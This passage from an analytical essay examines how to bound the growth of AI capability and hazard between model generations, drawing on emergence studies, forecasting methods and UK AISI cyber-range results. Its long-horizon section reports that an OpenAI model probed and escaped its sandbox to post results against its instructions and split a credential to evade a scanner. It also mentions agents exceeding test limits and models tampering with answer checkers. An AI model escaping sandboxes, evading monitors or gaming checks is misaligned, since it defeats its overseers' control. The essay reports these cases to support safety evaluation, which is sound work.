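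Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six emergent tasks, they found that loss on the correct answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. They still thought metrics were at best an incomplete explanation of emergence, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get exactly right. They also could not tell from the improving loss at what scale the scores would rise sharply.

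Later work found cases of emergence that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two broad multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only after pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still reports discontinuities on tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also disputes how Schaeffer and colleagues counted emergent cases. Their measure divides the total rise in score by the median rise from one model to the next. Four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would fall below their cutoff, because the total rise of 85 points divided by the median rise of 10 points is only 8.5.

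Much of this dispute does not affect a Lipschitz bound. If the four models are spaced at tenfold intervals, the smallest *L* that fits them is 70 points per tenfold increase, whether or not the ability is called emergent. As with reinforcement learning, the danger is estimating *L* from the flat part of a curve. A smoother metric helps if it shows the climb beginning earlier.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept that the choice of metric explains many of the jumps but doubt that this supports their own continuity assumption. The nonlinear score is often the one that matters. An attacker who gets nine steps of a ten-step intrusion right has not broken in, and users discover a new ability when it becomes useful to them. They also suspect hindsight, since researchers may choose the smooth metric only after seeing the jump on the natural one. For many tasks, such as writing code that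 passes its tests, there is no obvious smooth alternative.

One remedy they mention is to take many more samples from the model. A model that completes a task once in 1,000 attempts will probably score zero on 100 attempts, but 10,000 attempts should produce about ten successes. The developer can then see a rise from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent, like the one in the table, while whole-task success is still far below the danger level. This method directly measures the score the developer cares about, but it takes more computation.

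### Variation between random starts

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) think both sides of the debate have overlooked chance, because researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, from 200 random starts at each size, and tested them on 40 digits.

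At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others badly. As size increased, the most common result jumped, while the average over all random seeds rose more gradually. Performance could rise smoothly across sizes with one seed and jump suddenly with another. Baherwani and colleagues also found large differences between equal inputs, in models that learned the same skill at different points in training. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a smoother metric would remove these differences.

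They replaced exact match with the highest loss on any single token of the correct answer, averaged over the examples. They point out that the maximum of a fixed set of Lipschitz functions is itself Lipschitz, so this error score contains no hidden pass mark. The models still fell into two groups, which was possible because the guarantee covers only the step from losses to score, not the step from compute to losses. A developer can make the score change smoothly with the losses by choosing a suitable metric, but how much the losses differ between two models with the same compute depends on how models learn.

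Training large models hundreds of times was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took two trained models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their last layers at random and trained them further. They did this 80 times for each mix of training data. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10 per cent, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, every copy scored roughly at the guessing level or better. The groups also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, but the ordinary training loss of the same kind of model formed a single smooth cluster, so a team that watched only the training loss would have missed them.

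A bound can hold for the average score across possible training runs but not for the models a developer actually trains. Suppose that a run either fails, scoring 5 per cent, or succeeds, scoring 85, and that tenfold compute raises the chance of success from 20 to 40 per cent. The average score rises from 21 to 37, which is within a bound of 20 points per tenfold increase. But if the developer trains one model at each size, there is a 32 per cent chance that the smaller one fails and the larger one succeeds, in which case the score rises by 80 points.

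Training many small models can give developers some warning that a skill is attainable, because a few runs may succeed at sizes where most fail. In the addition experiments, the first successful models appeared abruptly, at three layers or at two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. It is unknown whether repeated small runs would give such warning for frontier models, since the largest model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters and the resets affected only part of it.

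### How well researchers can predict scores

Shah and colleagues rest their case for smoothness mainly on broad benchmarks, citing three studies from 2024. Owen extrapolated scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU to models with ten times the compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error rate over 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Ruan and colleagues analysed the scores of many model families on eight standard benchmarks and found that three underlying components explained them well. The first component rose smoothly over five orders of magnitude of compute, and Shah and colleagues read it as something like general competence. Ruan and colleagues could also predict abilities that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent.

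A forecasting error of 20 points over a tenfold step is large for a safety bound, because the bound has to hold in unlucky cases and not just on average. If the trend is a rise of 20 points and the result can exceed it by another 20, *L* has to be 40 points per tenfold increase instead of 20, which halves the permitted step.

Single tasks are harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed data from Gadre and colleagues, examining 46 tasks one at a time. They called a task predictable if its score followed a straight line after a simple exponential transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) met this criterion. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, were too noisy or suddenly improved.

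The 39 per cent figure understates the prospects for a safety bound, because a developer needs only a limit on how much scores can rise. A task on which larger models do worse counts as unpredictable in the study but doesn't threaten the bound. The main threats are breakthroughs and noise large enough to produce a big rise by chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho also caution that their data come from two projects and reflect current practice, which better methods may improve.

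Shah and colleagues' search for extreme cases is more reassuring. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump did not exceed 50 points. Two of the rare jumps from chance to above 90 per cent, by GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and by GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, followed increases in compute of about tenfold or more. Models trained with intermediate amounts of compute might have scored in between. Still, a jump of 50 points over a tenfold increase in compute requires an *L* of 50. With that *L*, a developer with a 20-point margin could increase compute by a factor of only 2.5.

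Better forecasting methods are improving on these results. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict task scores for the rest of a training run from its first fifth. The network's inputs are past scores and the model's probability for each of 256,000 tokens. These probabilities contain information that average loss discards, because two models with the same average loss can have very different spreads of token losses. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual method of fitting an S-shaped curve to average loss, even though the usual method was given the true future loss.

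For safety, the network's range of uncertainty may be more useful than its central forecast. A range meant to hold 80 per cent of the scores held 77.6 per cent, which leaves more than a fifth outside it. The method predicts later points within a run, for models of at most 12 billion parameters. A developer deciding how large to make the next model would need a harder prediction.

### When equal loss means equal capability

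A second line of research seems to contradict the 39 per cent figure. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints from models with different architectures, sizes, settings and training data. For each model they plotted loss on ordinary text against loss on the correct answers to test questions. The points followed a curve of the form

test loss = K · (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

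where *E₁* and *E₂* are the lowest losses that models trained on those data can reach on the ordinary text and on the test, and *K* and *κ* are fitted numbers. Changing the training data moved the curve a great deal. Changing the architecture hardly moved it, even between transformers and Mamba, a quite different design, and changes in size and training settings had little or no effect. So if two models have trained on the same data and reached the same loss, they should do about equally well on the tests.

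*Small-Scale Experiments* assumes a stronger version of this, that loss "fully captures capability" while the data stay fixed. To check this, it plots accuracy against loss for two versions of the transformer on a few easy tests, and all the points follow the same trend. Nicholas Lourie, one of its authors, is also the lead author of the study that found most tasks unpredictable.

The two findings are compatible because one compares models at the same loss and the other concerns how scores change as loss falls. Suppose a developer trains two architectures on the same data until both reach a loss of 1.90, and the first scores 30 per cent on a hacking test. By the equal-loss finding, the second should score about 30 per cent too, even if it needed only a third of the compute. Both should follow the same curve of score against loss, but neither finding determines the curve's shape, so the developer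 can't infer the score at a loss of 1.80. It could be 35 per cent or 80 per cent, and the evidence from the 46 tasks suggests that a simple curve through the earlier points will often predict it poorly.

Loss can also serve as an input. If the bound measures the distance between models by the fall in loss, a new architecture that reaches a lower loss with the same compute counts as a larger step, and the bound can allow for its gain in score. The developer still needs a limit *L* on how fast the score can rise as loss falls, and has to predict the next model's loss before training it.

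This correspondence is of limited use because it breaks when the training data change, and developers change their data often. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the answers, not accuracy, and their curve fitted well even for a Mamba model that never beat chance on one of the tests. A good fit therefore does not show when a model gains an ability. Loss on ordinary text also cannot show what post-training will add. Zhao and colleagues' models were trained on identical data and their training losses formed one smooth cluster, but their MMLU scores still fell into two groups. Equal loss probably implies equal capability for most skills most of the time, with exceptions near the point where a skill appears.

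### Single tests and averages

Gadre and colleagues could predict an average over 17 tasks to within a point, but most of the 46 tasks in the same project's data scaled irregularly when measured individually. Averaging explains much of the difference, because breakthroughs on different tasks come at different scales and rises on some tasks cancel falls on others. Random measurement errors also partly cancel. If they are independent, the error in an average of 25 tests of equal quality is a fifth of the error in one.

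A bound on an average is therefore easy to defend, but it can still hold when the score on a single test jumps, because one test barely moves the average. A constant *L* for the average of *n* tests allows any one of them a constant as large as *n* · *L*, or larger if others get worse. Indexes that combine many benchmarks into one number, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, have the same weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, made a modest gain on Ho and colleagues' general scale but a much larger one in coding.

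A safety team can instead apply the step rule to each dangerous skill and take the shortest step. The three tests below are invented, and their margins already allow for measurement error.

| Test | Margin (points) | *L* (points per tenfold increase) | Permitted step | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 10× |
| Writing working attacks | 15 | 50 | 0.3 | 2× |
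| Moving through a network unseen | 40 | 40 | 1.0 | 10× |

The developer may double its compute. The average of the three margins is 28 points and the average constant is 40, so a bound on the average score would have allowed a step of 0.7, or five times the compute. Over that step the second test could rise by 35 points, 20 more than its margin.

With 20 separate bounds, each 95 per cent certain and independent of the rest, the chance that at least one fails is 64 per cent. To reduce that chance, the team has to make each bound more cautious, which means a higher *L* and shorter steps. The team also cannot write a bound for a skill that nobody has thought to test. An average over a wide range of tests is more likely to show some sign of such a skill, so it is worth keeping as an additional check.

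### Scoring rules and test conditions

A benchmark's name does not fully specify the output. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two projects that shared ten tests and found that the trends looked different on three of them. Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, gave a clean scaling curve in one project and a curve that changed direction in the other. The projects used different architectures and question formats, and one offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend appeared in the other project, whose models covered a wider range.

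The required answer format can also create a jump. In Zhao and colleagues' MMLU experiments, the models scoring near zero did worse than guessing because they had not learned to reply with one of the options. A model that learns only the format goes from 0 to 25 per cent with no gain in knowledge. That rise should largely disappear if testers accept free-form answers or score the probabilities of the four options. A team measuring dangerous knowledge would want to remove it, but a team measuring how useful the model is to an unskilled attacker might want to keep it.

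The choice of prompt affects how fast a score rises with compute, as well as the score itself. Wei and colleagues describe chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. On mathematical word problems, it beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ FLOP. Suppose that a model scores 20 per cent with an ordinary prompt and 10 per cent with a chain of thought, and that for each tenfold increase in compute the first score rises by 5 points and the second by 30. A developer who extrapolates only from the best prompt so far will expect at most 25 per cent from a model with ten times the compute, but that model will score 40 per cent with a chain of thought. The constant for the best of several prompts is the largest constant of any of them, so the developer has to keep measuring prompts that do not yet help.

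The software around the model, often called the harness, has a similar effect. It supplies the tools, sets how many steps the model may take and controls what the model can look back on. On a test of computer use, Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet extra steps and a better prompt, which added 7 points. At 20 points per tenfold increase in training compute, that is more than doubling the compute would add. A developer who changes the harness between two models cannot tell how much of the rise came from the model.

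Testers also have to decide how to score a model that cheats. Suppose a model completes 50 of 100 tasks properly and passes another 20 by tampering with the program that checks its answers. It scores 50 per cent if the testers count those 20 as failures, 70 if they count them as passes, and 62.5 if they leave them out. That 20-point range is as large as the rise that a bound of 20 points allows for ten times the compute. The bound therefore has to specify one rule, and a developer who changes the rule or the harness should score the previous model again under the new one before calculating a slope. For a hacking test, it may be wise to report cheating separately, because breaking into the checking program takes some of the skill that the test is meant to measure.

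## Choosing the output: hazard

A team that has bounded the score on a hacking test still has to decide which score is dangerous. If the next model can score at most 60 per cent, the danger still depends on who will use it, how often, and how well their targets defend themselves, none of which affects the score. *Hazard* is the probability or expected size of severe harm from a model in a stated setting, so it includes these factors and allows a regulator to set the danger level *T* in terms of harm. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post by SaferAI, gives the example of nuclear power in the United States, where the regulator's benchmark is less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

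Hazard is also the hardest output to bound. The step rule starts from a measured output *y₀*, but measuring the yearly chance of a catastrophe directly would require waiting for several to occur. Developers have to estimate it from other quantities, which can change while the model stays the same.

### What hazard depends on

Hazard can be written as

H = h(c, t, a, n, d)

where *c* is the model's capability, *t* its tendency to cause harm, *a* the access people have to it, *n* the scale of use and *d* the strength of outside defences. Tendency covers both how often the model does something harmful unprompted and how readily it helps someone who asks for harm.

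For cyberattacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a more concrete version:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Wider access can increase the number of attackers, and heavier use can increase the number of attempts. Capability and defences mainly affect the last two factors. Because the factors multiply, a model that doubles all four raises expected damage 16-fold. On a logarithmic scale the four contributions add, so a developer could limit the growth of each factor and add the limits.

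All five components of hazard can change without any change in the model's parameters. Capability rises when users give the model better tools or more computation. Tendency depends on the instructions a model receives and on how long it works. Access can change overnight when safeguards are switched on or off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that government institutes comparing the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American rivals switched off safeguards that are on in the American models' public versions. An attacker gets less help from the public version of a model than from the tested one, even though the model is the same. Scale grows from thousands of queries in a small trial to billions in a popular product. Defences improve when companies install security updates, and fall behind when attackers adopt new AI models faster than their targets do.

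A bound on hazard fails if its only input is training compute, because two deployments of the same model are at distance zero, yet the one with ten times as many users may have nearly ten times the hazard. The bound must also specify the conditions of deployment, for example that safeguards stay on, nobody outside the company gets the parameters, and use stays below a million sessions a month. If the developer later changes one of these conditions, that counts as a step, even though the developer has trained nothing.

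### Many attempts

If each use of a model has a probability *p* of causing a serious failure, and uses are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of uses | Failure rate of 1 in a million | Failure rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Suppose the current model has the lower failure rate and the next model the higher one. At 100,000 uses, hazard rises from 9.5 to 63 per cent. A developer who tests each model 1,000 times will almost certainly see no failures from either. Seeing no failures in 1,000 tests rules out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, the next 1,000 uses would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure.

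A bound on the logarithm of *p* is easier to work with than a bound on *p* itself. When *p* is small, a tenfold rise in it can add at most about 70 percentage points to the chance of at least one failure, however many times the model is used. Increasing use has the same effect as increasing *p* by the same factor, so doubling the number of users reduces the safety margin as much as switching to a model that fails twice as often.

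Failures are not always independent. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents had gone beyond the limits of its tests in 10 of 122 runs. These were one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, by subtraction, nine of 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI counted 19 such actions, two with GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest with Mythos 5. Most of them came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. If failures cluster like this, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same average rate, but a single failure may do more damage.

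### The last bottleneck

Success at a whole task can rise much faster than success at each step, and it rises even more sharply when the step that was holding back the rest improves. In a hypothetical attack with five stages, a model succeeds 90 per cent of the time at four stages and 1 per cent of the time at the fifth, so the whole attack succeeds 0.7 per cent of the time. Raising the four good stages to 99 per cent increases this only to about 1 per cent. If the next model then raises the weak stage to 50 per cent, the attack succeeds 48 per cent of the time. A developer who counted only successful attacks would have seen almost no progress before the weak stage improved.

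*Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports how cybersecurity experts expect the bottlenecks in a ransomware attack on a small company to change as AI improves. Without AI, they expect attackers to fail more often at gaining extra privileges on a machine they have entered than at spreading to other machines. With the best AI of late 2025, they expect spreading to be harder. Getting into the network is the second-largest obstacle in both cases, but it matters less once AI can solve every task in the two benchmarks the experts considered. These are judgements about hypothetical attackers, but they suggest that the ability most worth testing changes from one model to the next.

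Attackers' finances can also create a threshold. A commenter on the post argued that the number of attacks may rise sharply once an attack becomes very profitable. Suppose an attempt costs $1,000 and a success pays $50,000. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the attacker loses $500 per attempt on average, and at 3 per cent gains $500. The success rate has tripled, but the number of attempts could grow far more, because attacking now makes money on average. The commenter also expected defenders to respond to heavy losses by improving their security, which would limit the rise.

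### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI has measured how far models get through a complete attack. It built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack by a model. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The table adds later results from The Decoder and NIST, the US standards institute.

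| Model | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 |
| Leading US models in the Kimi K3 comparison | 28.5 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the share of steps completed rose from 50 to 69 per cent, and the share of attacks completed rose from 0 to 30 per cent. A bound on completed attacks would need a constant about 1.6 times as large as a bound on steps would, however far apart the models are.

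The attempts were also more uneven than the averages suggest. Mythos Preview's three complete attacks account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts got about 18 steps in on average, not much further than Opus 4.6 got. Kimi K3's nine failed attempts averaged about 15 steps. These figures would fit a bottleneck near the middle of the attack, after which a model has a good chance of reaching the end, but averages alone cannot establish where the attempts stopped.

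The step counts gave some warning. If every step were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, an average of 16 steps would imply a 95 per cent success rate per step, and 22 per cent of attempts would complete the attack. This calculation would have overestimated Opus 4.6's results, but it would have shown that complete attacks were close.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the completion rate well. A model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the two Claude models had been equally likely to succeed, Mythos Preview would still have achieved all three complete attacks about one time in ten. The error allowance *e* in the step rule therefore has to be large for complete attacks, and could use up most of the margin before the developer takes any step.

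The result also changed without a new model release. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that this version finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never finished it. Models also got further when AISI let them process more text, up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI expected more gains beyond that limit.

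These tests do not measure real harm. The simulated attack begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, and AISI notes that the network has no active defenders and that the attacker faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests also do not show how many people would attempt such attacks, whether the public model would help them, or how much damage they would do. In terms of the hazard formula, AISI measured capability with the defences set close to zero.

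That makes the range easier than a real network with good security, so the completion rate may overstate the danger to a bank. It could understate the danger to a small company with poor security. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 97 per cent chance of getting through at least once in ten independent attempts.

### Length of use

A model can also become more hazardous because it works for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. During limited, monitored internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not captured and paused access.

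In one case the model was competing on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which ask for results on the public site GitHub. Its sandbox, an isolated environment, was meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, then got out and posted the results on GitHub.

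In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never read the whole credential. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A monitor that checks one action at a time can easily miss a sequence like this, because each action may look acceptable by itself.

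Length raises hazard in two ways. First, a longer run contains more chances to fail. With an independent 1 per cent chance of failure per hour, the chance of at least one failure is 8 per cent over eight hours and 82 per cent over a week. Second, some failures need time to develop. If a model takes an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, it will never escape during a 30-minute test, however many are run, and the many-attempts formula applied to those tests will give a hazard of zero. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so their tendency to break rules may grow with time.

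OpenAI gave no failure rates, and the new model differed from its predecessors in persistence as well as in how long it worked, so we can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the hazard came from working longer. The account is still good evidence that tests shorter than actual use can miss serious failures. OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

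### Whether the smooth curves matter

According to a commenter on Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI object to relying on smooth curves at all. The commenter says they think people will be able to look back and find some curves along which progress towards AGI was continuous. But they do not expect those curves to be the ones with the most practical impact, and they doubt that anyone could identify them in advance well enough to make strong predictions. If they are right, a bound on test scores could hold and still give a developer no protection.

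Kulveit replied that he could just as well expect some curves to jump, mostly ones that nobody cares about, so the disagreement is about the quantities that matter. Another commenter on the page raised one such quantity, arguing that even with slow progress, some AI system will be the first that is able to kill everyone. Yesterday's slightly weaker system did not have that option, so its good behaviour is poor evidence about what today's system will do. Kulveit proposed aiming for a world in which no single AI, however capable, is ever able to kill everyone. The commenter thought this might be unrealistic, because people would have to defend against many separate threats, including plagues, attacks on the power grid and manipulation into nuclear war, while constrained by laws and suspicions that would not hold back an AI out of human control.

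Another reply to the objection builds on Shah and colleagues' point that when one of a model's abilities jumps, its weaker abilities still limit the harm. If so, several bottlenecks would have to disappear at about the same time for a model to suddenly become *generally* dangerous.

The Last Ones is evidence against the strongest form of the objection. AISI had designed the attack as a chain of steps it could count, so it did not have to search for a smooth curve after Mythos Preview succeeded. The step counts showed Opus 4.6 already halfway through. However, they were a poor guide to when a model would first complete the attack. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Kimi K3 averaged 17 and finished once.

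OpenAI's long-running model fits the objection better, since the company's tests did not measure the quantity that turned out to matter, escapes per long run, so nobody could have extrapolated it. But the case also fits Kulveit's view that intermediate systems give people a chance to learn. The model was persistent enough to reveal the problem, and OpenAI could still pause it and change its safeguards.

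The bottleneck reply also has a mixed record. In April, Mythos Preview could take over one simulated network but got stuck on the other. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed both, so the second obstacle delayed it by about a month. Both networks test hacking, so the results don't show whether bottlenecks in planning, persuasion or biology would disappear together. A bottleneck that delays danger also makes the eventual rise steeper, as in the attack with one weak stage. When only one obstacle is left, a record of failed attacks gives little reassurance, and the developer should test that obstacle directly.

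### Turning test scores into risk estimates

The simplest way to connect a test to hazard is to declare a score dangerous. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends a "safety score" of 0.6 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as an early-warning threshold for how much a model helps human attackers. Developers can apply such a threshold immediately, but it does not change with the number of people who have access to the model.

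SaferAI builds risk models to estimate the harm itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims to support claims that a score above some level implies a stated level of risk with 90 per cent confidence. Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading state agencies. They first estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, all without AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. A simulation drew values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a distribution for yearly damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also combines uncertain factors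 in a network of linked probabilities, with phishing as its case study.

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues' models gave a higher expected damage with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI. For an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks, they gave still higher damage and greater uncertainty. These estimates form a curve of hazard against test score, which a developer would need in order to choose an *L* for hazard.

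But the curve depends heavily on who estimates it. Nine human experts estimated one scenario, which took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, while simulated experts based on a language model estimated all nine scenarios. On the shared scenario, the two groups mostly agreed on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. If the danger level is a hundred times the present hazard, the margin is 2 on a log₁₀ scale, and an error of a factor of ten would use up half of it.

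Some results are probably artefacts. In two scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the best current AI reduces the damage. One reason they gave was that unreliable tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates without AI. When a few extreme outcomes account for much of the expected damage, a narrower range lowers the average even if the typical estimate stays the same. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

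SaferAI has not yet checked the models against real incidents, and the models assume constant defences and independent factors. The commenter who raised the profit threshold considered such omissions more serious than errors in the individual estimates, and suggested asking experts directly for the total damage. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and agree on, and that separate factors show where the risk comes from. The commenter objected that if experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, their agreement hides their doubts about the model that combines the factors. The objection seems right for choosing a constant, where the total matters, but the separate factors are still useful for finding the bottleneck.

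Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, took on a narrower problem. They kept the model fixed and forecast how the chance of a bad answer grows with the number of queries. Each query has its own probability *p* of producing the bad answer, so the chance of at least one in *n* queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A few unusually effective queries often account for most of this, and a small test may contain none of them. The method therefore extrapolates from the worst queries in the test:

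1. For each test query, estimate *p*, either from the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest *p* and convert each value to the score −ln(−ln *p*).
3. Fit a straight line to these scores against the logarithm of *n*, where a query that ranks in the top 1 per cent counts as *n* = 100.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in actual use.

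Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, and the worst in 1,000 produces one once in 1,000 samples. The line then predicts harmful answers in about 0.6 per cent of samples for the worst query in 10,000 and 2 per cent for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the worst query's probability 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the queries. For the chance of at least one harmful answer, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That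 is a large error for a safety margin, but the simpler method was off by a factor of about 300.

The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the tests, and the new queries always came from the same source as the test queries. But real attackers change their approach when it fails, and users find new things to do with a model. The fitted line also describes only one model. A developer can use it to decide how far to expand access to a model it has already tested, but has to measure the probabilities again for the next model.

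## Setting the constant

Once a developer has chosen an input and an output, it has to put a number on *L*. Suppose a model scores 10 points below the danger level, after allowing for measurement error. The step rule then gives these increases in training compute:

| *L* (points per tenfold increase) | Permitted step | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 10× |
| 20 | 0.5 | 3.2× |
| 40 | 0.25 | 1.8× |
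| 100 | 0.1 | 1.26× |
| 400 | 0.025 | 1.06× |

If the true constant is 40 and the developer uses 20, it could take a step of 0.5, and the score could rise by 20 points over that step, twice the margin. The next model may still be safe, because *L* describes the steepest stretch of the curve and the step may cross a gentler one. A developer can therefore use too low a constant for several models in a row without harm, and come to trust it.

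If the developer uses 400, it can increase compute by only 6 per cent at a time. Reaching ten times the compute would take 40 rounds of tests, even if the score never changed.

Fiedler and colleagues measured both kinds of error for SafeOpt, the algorithm that tries only options it can certify as safe. SafeOpt needs both *L* and a limit on the function's *norm*, which roughly measures how much and how rapidly the function varies. They varied the limit on the norm rather than *L*. They used 100 test functions with a true norm of 10, and ran the algorithm 10,000 times on each.

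| Norm limit given to SafeOpt | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% |
| 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% |

The low limit was almost harmless on average across the 100 functions, but an AI developer has only one function and doesn't know whether it is the worst one. With the correct limit, however, nearly a third of the runs could not start.

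### Past slopes

The most direct way to choose *L* is to measure how steeply the output has risen before. A developer can calculate the slope between each record score and the one before it, take the steepest as *L*, and test it on the next record. Comparing neighbouring records is enough, because the slope between two distant records is an average of the slopes in between and cannot exceed the steepest of them.

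The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has enough records for a trial. The trial has to use days between releases as its input. Training compute would be better, but Epoch AI lists no compute figure for most closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It does list figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 but labels them speculative. By those figures, Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored 3 points lower on the index.

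In Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026, the steepest rise between records from GPT-4 up to June 2024 was from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. The record rose from 127.61 to 128.80 in 34 days. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then set a new record of 130.00 on 20 June. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, 84 days later, on 12 September.

- Steepest earlier slope: 1.19 / 34 = 0.035 points per day
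- Rise allowed over 84 days: 0.035 × 84 = 2.9 points
- Actual rise, to o1-mini: 136.64 − 130.00 = 6.6 points

The record rose by more than twice what the bound allowed. The next table repeats the calculation for each record from Claude 3 Opus, the first model to overtake GPT-4, through o3. The last column uses the steepest slope known before each release.

| New record | Days since the last record | Rise (points) | Slope (points per year) | Rise allowed (points) |
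|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 352 | 0.32 | 0.3 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 40 | 1.10 | 10.0 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 1.19 | 12.8 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 | 1.20 | 11.5 | 1.3 |
| o1-mini | 84 | 6.64 | 28.9 | 2.9 |
| o1 | 96 | 6.03 | 22.9 | 7.6 |
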